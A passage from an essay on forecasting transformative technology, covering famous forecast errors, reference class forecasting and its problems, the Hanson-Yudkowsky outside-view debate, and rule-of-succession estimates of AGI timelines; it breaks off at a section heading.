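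Hinton's forecast looks less wrong where the work is narrower. iKang, a Chinese preventive medicine company with more than 150 branches, interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, found that iKang reduced its number of radiologists after giving the first reading to AI. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that treats many complicated cases, increased its number of radiologists by 55% over the past decade. Routine screening is much closer to the single task that Hinton had in mind, so his forecast will probably come true there first.

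### Exponential growth read as linear

Forecasters can also be too late because they underestimate a trend already under way. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that the world's solar capacity would reach about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level around the beginning of 2015 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2024.

The agency made much the same error year after year. Each new edition started from a higher level, because people had installed more panels than the last edition predicted, but the agency again forecast that annual installations would stay roughly flat or grow slowly. If annual installations are flat, the total grows in a straight line, but actual annual installations grew by a large percentage in most years.

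Suppose installers add 10 gigawatts this year. If they add the same amount in each of the next ten years, they will add 100 gigawatts in total. If the amount they add grows by 30% a year, the total will be about 554 gigawatts. The two forecasts differ by only 3 gigawatts in the first year, so someone who checks after a year might not notice much wrong.

The agency says in its defence that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario worked out what would follow from the policies that governments had adopted or announced, but governments kept adopting stronger ones and panels kept getting cheaper. This is a fair defence of any single edition but a poor one of a long run of editions that all missed in the same direction, because by then the agency could have seen that policies tended to get stronger and projected that too.

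### Mechanisms the forecaster did not know about

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and knew more about it than almost anyone. In September 1933 he spoke to the British Association, and the next day *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

He was discussing the process that Cockcroft (who would later present ZETA) and Ernest Walton had used in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, when they split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed, and the experiment used much more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about this, and physicists still don't get power that way.

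He wrongly generalised from the processes he knew to all possible ones. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory in 1932, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* and thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus would release neutrons that split more nuclei. He applied for a patent in 1934, and Hendry and Lawson mention that it was broad enough to cover the principle of fusion. But Szilard did not know of an element that would sustain the reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find that neutrons split uranium until December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later.

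The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 and *The Independent* in October 1903 that a useful flying machine would need some new metal or new force, and that human flight might be one of the problems people can never solve. By the second article, he could point to Samuel Langley's government-funded aircraft, which had just fallen into the Potomac. Eight weeks later, without any new discovery in physics, the Wright brothers flew four times at Kitty Hawk, the last time for 59 seconds.

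Newcomb argued mainly from scale. If a builder doubles every dimension of a small flying model, the wings have four times the area but the machine weighs eight times as much. Each square metre of wing must then lift twice the weight, and this load keeps rising as the machine gets bigger. The geometry is correct, but lift rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can carry its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). A builder does not have to enlarge every part in proportion, either. The Wrights used light frames braced with wire, efficient propellers and a petrol engine. They also worked out how to control a glider in flight, which Newcomb's calculation left out.

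The Wrights had made hundreds of controlled glides in 1902, so the means of flight already existed when Newcomb wrote his second article. He either didn't know about the glides or didn't see what they meant. The prospects for flight were hard to judge even for the people working on it. Wilbur Wright said in 1908 that after a bad season in 1901 he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

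Predictions about how soon computers would master the board game Go were wrong because of a new method. Chess programs search through possible moves, and a chess position allows about 35 of them. A Go position allows about 250, and writing a rule to judge who is ahead is also much harder in Go than in chess. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best people at Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in *Wired* that it would take perhaps ten more years. His program had just beaten a leading professional, but only with a head start of four stones.

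AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Like earlier programs, it searched through moves, but it used neural networks, trained on expert games and on games against itself, to choose which moves to consider and to estimate who was ahead. Coulom's error was much smaller than Hut's but is more instructive, because he knew the field and its recent rate of improvement. His guess was reasonable if programs kept improving by the same methods.

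### Whether anyone could have recognised the causes beforehand

| Case | Forecast | What happened | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1958: 10 to 50 years, probably 20 or more | None on sale in 2026 | Demonstration taken for a product |
| Driverless cars | 2015–16: by about 2020 or 2021 | Public service in one area in 2020, in 15 US cities in 2026 | Demonstration taken for a product; slow adoption |
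| Human-level machines | 1965: 20 years; 1967: a generation | Did not arrive in that time | One solved part taken for the whole |
| Radiologists | 2016: outperformed in 5 to 10 years | More radiologists in the US, fewer at iKang | One solved part taken for the whole; slow adoption |
| Solar power | 2010: about 180 gigawatts in 2024 | Reached around the start of 2015 | Exponential growth read as linear |
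| Atomic energy | 1933: no prospect | First reactor in 1942 | Mechanism that nobody had found |
| Powered flight | 1901–03: perhaps never | December 1903 | Mechanism that the forecaster did not know about |
| Computer Go | 1997: 100 years or more; 2014: perhaps ten | 2016 | Mechanism that nobody had yet made work |

The labels are a matter of judgement and are easier to apply once the outcome is known. Still, people at the time could have foreseen several of these errors. Time printed a list of what ZETA had not achieved in the same article as Cockcroft's forecast. Anyone at the energy agency could have compared its old projections with the actual installations.

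By 2016, someone who looked at how earlier technology had changed radiology, as well as at how fast image recognition was improving, would have had unusually direct evidence for doubting Hinton's advice. Mousa recounts that American regulators approved software for reading mammograms in 1998, after it had done well in trials, and that by 2010 doctors used it for about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, the clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, yet no hospital in Mousa's account laid off radiologists, because doctors ordered more scans.

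Some people did give warnings. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2022) explains that he published dated predictions about self-driving cars and AI in January 2018 because he saw an "immense amount of hype". He knew from experience what it takes to turn a working prototype into a product.

Unknown mechanisms are much harder to allow for. Forecasters had about a year's notice in Go, because in December 2014 two groups published neural networks that were good at predicting experts' moves. They had almost none for atomic energy. Szilard had the right idea in 1933, but plenty of physicists have had similar ideas that came to nothing, and he could not show that his was different until 1938. A forecaster can leave some probability for an unexpected discovery, but Rutherford had no way to know how much to leave.

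A warning sign is also useful only if it is less common among forecasts that succeed, and these eight cases can't show whether it is. When President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961 of landing on the Moon within the decade, the United States had put one man in space for fifteen minutes. That was very far from a Moon landing, which took place in 1969. The people who planned the atomic bomb in 1941 had no working reactor, and they succeeded in four years. Perhaps it helped that a government paid for both projects and that neither had to win over customers, insurers or regulators. If so, the distance between a demonstration and a product matters less than who has to accept the result.

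A forecaster who always extended exponential growth would have done well on solar panels but very badly on nuclear reactors. In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected nuclear power to keep growing rapidly and to reach several thousand gigawatts by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350.

### How famous errors distort the picture

People remember these forecasts because they were wrong, so the cases can't show how often forecasters are wrong. The studies of large samples are better evidence for that, despite their faults. An even split between early and late errors also doesn't mean that the two are equally common, since any author can pick four of each.

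The two kinds of error also become visible in different ways. A forecast that something will never happen can be proved wrong in a day, but it can never be proved right. Those who doubted in 1964 that there would be a permanent Moon base by 1984 were correct, but nobody quotes them, so lists of foolish sceptics include only people who doubted things that later happened. Errors of optimism, by contrast, can shrink with time. Driverless cars looked like a plain failure in January 2024 but now look more like a delay.

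Retelling also makes the errors look worse. People turn Cockcroft's 10 to 50 years into 20, often omit the "ten years" from Hinton's remark, and leave out that Ford limited his claim to certain areas. They say Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in general, although most of his reasoning concerned the experiments he had seen. Cockcroft gave a wide range and still missed, and Coulom was an expert making a modest guess, but a reader who knows only the short versions will conclude that the forecasters were careless and that a careful forecaster could easily do better.

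The distortion matters most for forecasts that a trend will change. Go is the clearest of these cases in which a measured rate of improvement suddenly rose, and it is famous because the rise surprised people. Many other games and technologies kept improving at about their old rates, which didn't make the news. An estimate of how often trends change would have to start from a list of trends chosen without knowing how they turned out.

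## Reference classes and the problem of choosing one

A reference class here would be a list of past trends, and a forecaster could start from how often those trends changed instead of from the details of the new case. Psychologists and planners have turned this idea into a procedure, and there is some evidence that it helps, but the forecaster still has to choose which past trends belong in the class.

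### From a class to a forecast

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished between singular information, about the case itself, and distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. For a publisher estimating the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scarce and unreliable.

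Plans often run late partly because many things can delay them, even if each is unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who allow extra time usually allow too little, because they stay close to their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky called this underestimation the planning fallacy, and recommended asking how long similar projects usually take instead of what might go wrong with the current one.

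Their procedure for correcting a forecast has five steps. Suppose an editor thinks a manuscript will sell 12,000 copies. She first chooses a reference class, such as novels of the same type, and then finds out how their sales vary. The average is 4,000. Her own estimate of 12,000 is the third step. The fourth is to work out how good such estimates are, for example by asking how often she could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If she would be right 80% of the time, 2 × 0.8 − 1 gives 0.6, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Kahneman and Tversky use this as a rough substitute for the correlation between her predictions and actual sales. The last step is to keep only that fraction of the distance between her estimate and the average:

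4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If she could do no better than guess, she should predict 4,000 for every book, however much she liked it.

Knowing about the case also reduces uncertainty less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, if the information about the case has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the range of likely outcomes is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. The range is still 80% as wide with a correlation of 0.6, and 92% as wide with 0.4. People tend to give much narrower ranges. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, when people gave a range they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time.

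Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had systematically evaluated it. They also discussed the objection that a forecaster who always adjusts predictions towards the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by mistaking many ordinary ones for exceptional. A publisher can tolerate missing the occasional bestseller, but the method is less useful for forecasting whether a long trend is about to break, because it will nearly always predict that the trend will continue.

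Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information to use, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Forecasters can sometimes find a class by changing the question. The costs of developing different new products are hard to compare, for instance, but percentage overruns are easier to compare, because optimistic planners make similar mistakes in many fields.

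Kahneman saw this problem in his own work and later described it with Dan Lovallo. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. He asked everyone to write down how many months the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg (2006) adds in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that schools rarely used the curriculum.

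The expert already knew about the other teams, but he hadn't used that knowledge in his own estimate until someone asked him about them. This makes a good story, but it is weak evidence because the reference class came from one man's memory. Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey did not meet scientific standards. People also have more reason to retell the story because the outside view proved more accurate.

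### How much to add to a budget

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the method into a set procedure for public works. He and his colleagues had found that construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. If bad data or crude models were the cause, he argues, the errors should have averaged out near zero and shrunk as the models improved. He blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding.

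In Flyvbjerg's version, a planner collects comparable finished projects, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. For the British Department for Transport, he and the consultancy Cowi used 172 road projects, 80% of which overran by no more than 32%. A new road estimated at £100 million should therefore have a budget of £132 million if the government wants an 80% chance of staying within it. This assumes that the new road is no more or less risky than the 172 projects.

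| Chance of overrun the funder will accept | Budget for a £100 million road | Budget for a £100 million rail project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £115 million | £140 million |
| 20% | £132 million | £157 million |
| 10% | £145 million | £168 million |

A funder with many projects might accept the 50% figure, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. A funder with a single project and no reserves needs a larger margin.

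The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the 57% uplift for rail to the base cost and got £400 million. The city opened a shortened tram line in 2014, late and well over budget, but its route combined parts of two planned lines, so its cost can't be used to check Arup's figure.

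Planners can also adjust the uplift for what is special about a project, but this can easily let optimism back in. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only if the managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise warns that adjustments without objective evidence may bring the bias back. If the curriculum team had told itself that it was more talented than the others, the outside view would have made no difference.

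Flyvbjerg claims that reference class forecasting bypasses human bias, including deliberate bias, by going directly to past outcomes. This seems too strong, since somebody still has to choose which past outcomes to use. A promoter who wants a low estimate can argue for a class of unusually well-run projects. Flyvbjerg himself recommends independent reviewers and penalties for misleading forecasts, because people who benefit from a wrong number won't want a better method.

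He also says the method is weakest for unfamiliar technologies, where a suitable class is harder to find, and for outcomes more extreme than any in the past, which it may miss. It helps most when managers use familiar technology to do something new to them, such as building a city's first metro.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best experimental evidence on training people to use comparison classes comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and others. It competed in forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the project's volunteers to take a short course or no course, to test whether the training made them more accurate. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia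 would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

The course took less than an hour. It covered comparison classes and base rates, but also averaging several estimates, using statistical models and recognising common biases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained group, so a forecaster who would otherwise have scored 0.20 would score between about 0.18 and 0.19. The improvement was modest, but it appeared in all four years.

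It is less clear how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the first year, a third group was taught instead to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and it did about as well as the group that had learned about base rates. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used, and the forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate. The researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each question, but they had not assigned the principles at random, so better forecasters may have been more likely to look for comparison classes.

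Some of the questions were about events that sceptics might call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. Comparison classes still seem to have helped, which is a reason not to dismiss them whenever a case has no exact precedent. But lead times were short and most questions concerned familiar kinds of events, like elections, treaties and missile tests, so the experiments provide little evidence about events that would change how the world works.

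### When a case belongs to several classes

The English logician John Venn noticed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Even if both statistics were true, an Englishman with tuberculosis would belong to both classes and couldn't tell from the statistics whether he should go.

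The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this difficulty the reference class problem. He recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". The mathematician Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule but corrects it by adding that a forecaster shouldn't narrow the class by irrelevant features. Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle Venn's puzzle, because its two classes are both narrower than the general population and neither contains the other. Reichenbach thought the only option in such cases was to collect data on the people who belonged to both classes.

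In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that could guide a decision, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. If probability is the share of equally possible cases, it depends on how someone divides up the cases. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, it depends on which features count as part of the set-up. If it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, it depends on what someone includes in the evidence.

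Someone who treats probability as personal confidence can avoid the reference class problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then nothing makes a 90% forecast more reasonable than a 10% one. If she adds a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, she has to decide which frequencies to match. Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition, such as "given that he is English", so there is no single correct probability to find. This view removes part of the puzzle, but a forecaster who has to act still doesn't know which condition to use.

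Lawyers have the same difficulty choosing a reference class. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and must show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will compare her with a group whose ordinary risk is low, women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the other side will compare her with smokers. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her, which is too few people for statistics.

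Cheng proposes treating the choice of a reference class as a familiar statistical problem, choosing how complicated a model should be. Someone predicting students' grades from their hours of study could draw a straight line through the data or a curve that bends to meet every point. The line may miss a real pattern, but the curve will fit random variation and so predict new students' grades badly. A very broad reference class is like the line, and a very narrow one is like the curve. Statisticians have formulas that balance fit against complexity, and Cheng thinks courts can use them to compare reference classes.

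Suppose cost overruns vary with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and a planner can average the overruns of either 4 very similar projects or 100 loosely similar ones. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, which gives 40/√4 = 20 points for the narrow class and 40/√100 = 4 points for the broad one. The broad class's true average may differ from that of the very similar projects, but the broad class still gives the better estimate unless the difference exceeds about 19.6 points (the square root of 20² − 4²). A planner with only a few close precedents may therefore do better using many rough ones.

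Cheng sets out the proposal in full in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), where he acknowledges that it can only be used to compare the reference classes on offer, because nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything. That is enough for a court, where each side proposes a class, but a forecaster with no opponent has to think of the candidates herself and may miss the best one.

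Franklin prefers to begin by asking which features of a case are relevant, meaning correlated with the outcome. For Franklin, the right reference class contains the cases that share all of those features. A judge once had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled into New York on seven earlier trips. The court used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but other toll collectors would be no guide to how much heroin he carried.

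This works well when there are many such cases. When there are none, Franklin calls the problem "unsolved". He borrows an example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. The two classes support opposite conclusions about whether a Texan philosopher is a millionaire, and any compromise between them is unreliable.

The reference class problem is smaller for someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) distinguishes this case from a single prediction. A hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients can check whether its probabilities are right on average for men, for smokers and for many overlapping groups, and correct them where they are wrong. It still can't show that its probability for a particular patient is right. Most forecasts about transformative technologies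 are single predictions.

### AI research in four classes

Suppose someone asks whether AI systems will take over most AI research within ten years and greatly speed up AI progress. At least four reference classes are plausible for this event.

One reference class is announced breakthroughs, in which researchers show that something works and predict that it will soon transform a field. It would include the ZETA fusion machine and Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Nobody has a complete list of these cases, so there is no real base rate. The nearest substitutes are success rates for ambitious forecasts, which ranged from 14% in Fye and colleagues' sample of longer-range forecasts to about 45% for Kahn and Wiener's list. A forecaster using this class would put the chance of arrival by the announced date below one half and expect a dependable product to come long after the demonstration.

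AI might instead belong with general-purpose technologies, inventions such as steam power, electricity and computers that spread through most of the economy. Their benefits tend to arrive slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described how American factories took about forty years from Edison's first power stations to get most of their mechanical power from electric motors. Owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working before they gained much. If AI follows this pattern, it would change research a great deal but gradually. Change may come faster than this comparison suggests, since an AI laboratory that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade many other firms to rebuild their factories.

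A third possibility is to treat AI researchers as one more occupation that machines might take over. Telephone operators lost nearly all their work, but this took most of a century after the first automatic exchange in the 1890s. Radiologists became more numerous after software learned to read some scans. In this class, machines usually take over some tasks while people do the rest, and the remaining tasks limit the gain. Image reading was 36% of radiologists' work in the study that Mousa cites. If software did all of it instantly and the other tasks took as long as before, each radiologist could handle only 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as many cases. A forecaster using this class would therefore expect AI to help researchers for a long time without replacing them, and to speed up their work only to a limited extent until it can do nearly all of it.

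The last class contains changes in the growth rate of the whole economy, the most obvious being those brought by farming and industry. Two such changes in about 12,000 years, or one every 6,000 years, gives a chance of about 1 in 600 for any particular decade. But this treats a decade of the Stone Age as equivalent to a decade with millions of scientists. Counting by the amount of research done, or by how much the economy had grown since the last change, would give a much higher figure. The class has too few members to support much of a rate, but it shows that such changes happen and can be enormous. The economist Robin Hanson has used it to suggest how fast an economy might grow after the next one.

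Some of these four answers are compatible. AI could automate most research tasks slowly and still change economic growth eventually. But the four give very different chances of a large speed-up within ten years, from a fraction of 1% to perhaps 30% or 40%. Averaging them doesn't help much, because the result depends on how many classes the forecaster happened to think of. The average of 30% and 0.2% is about 15%, and adding another class with a rate near zero lowers it to about 10%.

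Cheng's method can't choose between the classes for automated AI research either, because it needs many known outcomes to test each class against. As with the Texan philosopher, no past case combines the relevant features, since no earlier technology has carried out the research that improves it.

The classes are still useful for judging how confident a forecast should be. None of them supports near-certainty that AI will transform research by a particular date. Someone who is nearly certain that it will needs strong evidence about AI itself, such as a measured trend, and should be able to say why that evidence outweighs the historical record. Only the growth class supports near-certainty that it won't, and only if time is counted in calendar years. Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, also depends on what counts as a trial.

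### The dispute over the outside view

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated this question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson wanted to forecast the effects of advanced AI by comparing it with earlier jumps in economic growth. He distrusted arguments from new theories about how an AI might improve itself, because convincing mechanisms are very easy to invent. He argued that people should first test such ideas on familiar cases, then use the ones that worked to think about an unfamiliar future.

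In his reply, *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view does better on problems with similar causes, particularly where people tend to be optimistic and unexpected trouble is common, as in the curriculum project. But he thought the outside view failed for new kinds of events, where the underlying causes have changed, because people would only argue about which past cases were similar. He recommended thinking through the causes of these events and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the considerations pointed strongly one way.

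Eliezer Yudkowsky has called arguments over which class to use "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with one of its own. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end discussions. Someone who says that she takes the outside view and her opponent doesn't has given herself a reason to ignore every detail the opponent mentions.

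Yudkowsky seems right that the evidence for comparison classes is limited. The experiments that support them used short-term questions or ordinary projects, and don't show that the method works when only two or three distant precedents exist. But these limits don't make the inside view reliable. Simon and Minsky reasoned in detail about how thinking machines would develop, and both were decades too early. Yudkowsky's rule of drawing only loose conclusions from the inside view is sensible, although he used such reasoning to reach a strong conclusion, that an AI which improved itself could become far more capable very quickly.

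Hanson's position also has a weakness, because he needs a judgement about causes to decide that AI resembles farming and industry more than it resembles, say, the telephone. That judgement already determines much of the forecast, and the past cases only supply the numbers. But farming and industry were also new in kind when they arrived, so AI's newness doesn't prove that we can learn nothing from them.

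In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and say what they mean instead. The phrase once meant reference class forecasting, he wrote, but people had come to use it for many other things, such as extrapolating a trend, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to the majority of experts, or doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. "Inside view" had become just as vague. Some of these methods may be good, but the evidence for reference class forecasting isn't evidence for all of them, and using one name for them makes the weaker ones seem better supported than they are.

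He also rejected the argument that, because advanced AI is unprecedented, forecasters must use the outside view. He thought the lack of precedent made the outside view less useful, since reference classes work best when there are many earlier cases.

Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow and would prevent a good deal of confusion. If someone says that, on the outside view, AI won't automate research by 2035, they might mean that similar predictions usually failed, that a trend points to a later date, that most experts disagree, or that the idea sounds absurd. A reader can look up evidence for the first three but not for the last.

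## What a long run of non-arrival says about the next year

Past attempts at the same goal are another possible reference class. Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and seventy years later nobody has built a machine that can do everything people can do with their minds. The base rate is therefore zero, but that doesn't mean the chance for next year is zero, because every invention has a base rate of zero until somebody makes it. The rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability.

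### From seventy failures to a forecast

Suppose 99 equally good javelin throwers each throw once, and the spectators don't know how long the longest throw was. Then a 100th thrower, who is just as good, tries to beat it. Each of the 100 is equally likely to have the longest throw, so her chance of beating it is 1/100.

She fails, and so do the next 69 throwers. That makes 169 throws, so the next thrower has a 1/170 chance of producing the longest yet. The chance is lower because seventy failures are evidence that the mark is a very long throw. Somebody will beat it within the next ten throws if the longest of all 179 throws is one of the last ten, and the probability of that is 10/179, or about 5.6%.

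For AI, let each year of research be one attempt, or trial, and call the chance of success on the first trial 1/k. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(n + k)

and the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(n + k + m − 1).

With n = 70 and k = 100, this gives human-level AI a 0.6% chance of arriving in the next year and a 5.6% chance within ten years.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to know the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He set k at 2, which makes success and failure equally likely at the start. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes the same calculation for AI. In 1956, Laplace's version would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far too optimistic for any ambitious research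 project.

| First-trial probability | Chance, as of 1956, of success within 70 years | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 59% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 6.5% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The starting assumption largely decides the answer. Someone who gives the first year a 1/1000 chance of success will, after seventy failures, still give the next year 1/1070. Someone who was almost certain of success in the first year would, after the same seventy failures, give the next ten years a chance of about 12%. A forecaster who gives those ten years 1% therefore can't justify it by the seventy failures alone. Under this rule, she must also have thought at the start that the problem would probably take centuries.

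### Choosing the first-trial probability

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is a detailed attempt to choose k sensibly. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has heard only how much work and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. A prior is a probability someone holds before seeing further evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it uses the record of other ambitious projects but ignores what AI systems can do.

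Choosing which projects to compare is the reference class problem again, and Davidson used four classes. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. The 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious estimate was a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years, which makes k about 300. His optimistic estimate was 50% within 50 years, which makes k about 50.

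Notable mathematical conjectures provided better data but resemble AGI less. An open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson also looked at developments that transformed work and society. He assumed that there had been two and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress, which gave an upper limit of 1/130. Finally, he applied his method to all the transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 and found that a first-trial probability above 1/100 would imply implausibly many successes.

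Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and his forecast ran another 16 years, to 2036. He calculated the chance of AGI by then as 16/(64 + 300 + 15), or 4.2%. He also tried counting each failure twice, in case the rule gave failures too little weight, but this only lowered the result to 3.6%.

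### Counting effort instead of years

Ten people working on a problem for a year are less likely to solve it than ten thousand, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much research AGI would need. By this measure, going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of researchers' work is as promising as going from one million to two million.

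A field that grows by a steady percentage gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. Davidson used growth of 4.3% a year for a typical field, based on American research between 1930 and 2014, and 11% a year for AI. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure become about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With k still at 300, the chance is 40/(159 + 300 + 39), or 8%, about twice the calendar figure.

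Fast growth raises the chance only up to a point, because it adds to both past failures and future attempts. If the number of trials per year is the same before and after 2020, the chance by 2036 can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however many trials there are each year.

Davidson's remaining definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. To compare computing power with research, he used an OpenAI finding about image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. He also tried estimates from biology, such as the computation a human brain does by age 30.

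These methods gave an average probability of 15% by 2036. They gave equal weight to two assumptions about the most expensive training run by then, that it would cost $100 million or that it would cost $100 billion. Within a few years, AI developers had spent more than $100 million on a single run.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
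| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the combined estimate, Davidson assigned some probability to AGI being impossible, and he reduced the weight of any version of the rule under which AGI by 2020 was very likely. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years are left.

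### When trials come faster

Seventy failures are evidence about the chance of success per trial, not about how many trials the next ten years will contain. Suppose AI systems took over AI research and packed 100 trials into those ten years. With the same seventy failures and k = 100 as before, the chance of success would be 100/(70 + 100 + 99), or about 37%, instead of 5.6%. At the old rate of trials, no choice of k could give more than 12.5% for ten years, so a forecaster who gives a higher figure under this rule must expect the rate to change.

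But 100 trials may require an enormous amount of research. If total AI research has grown by 11% a year and each such increase counts as one trial, fitting 100 trials into ten years would mean multiplying all the AI research ever done by 1.11¹⁰⁰, or about 34,000. If AI systems made annual research ten times what it would otherwise have been, the decade would contain only about 28 trials, and the chance of success would be about 14%. A forecaster who uses the 37% figure should say what she counts as a trial.

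She also has to estimate how likely the speed-up is. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of 100 trials and an 80% chance of the usual ten, her overall probability is 0.2 × 37% + 0.8 × 5.6%, or about 12%. If governments instead restricted AI research so that the decade contained only five trials, the chance would be 2.9%.

### Whether research resembles a series of trials

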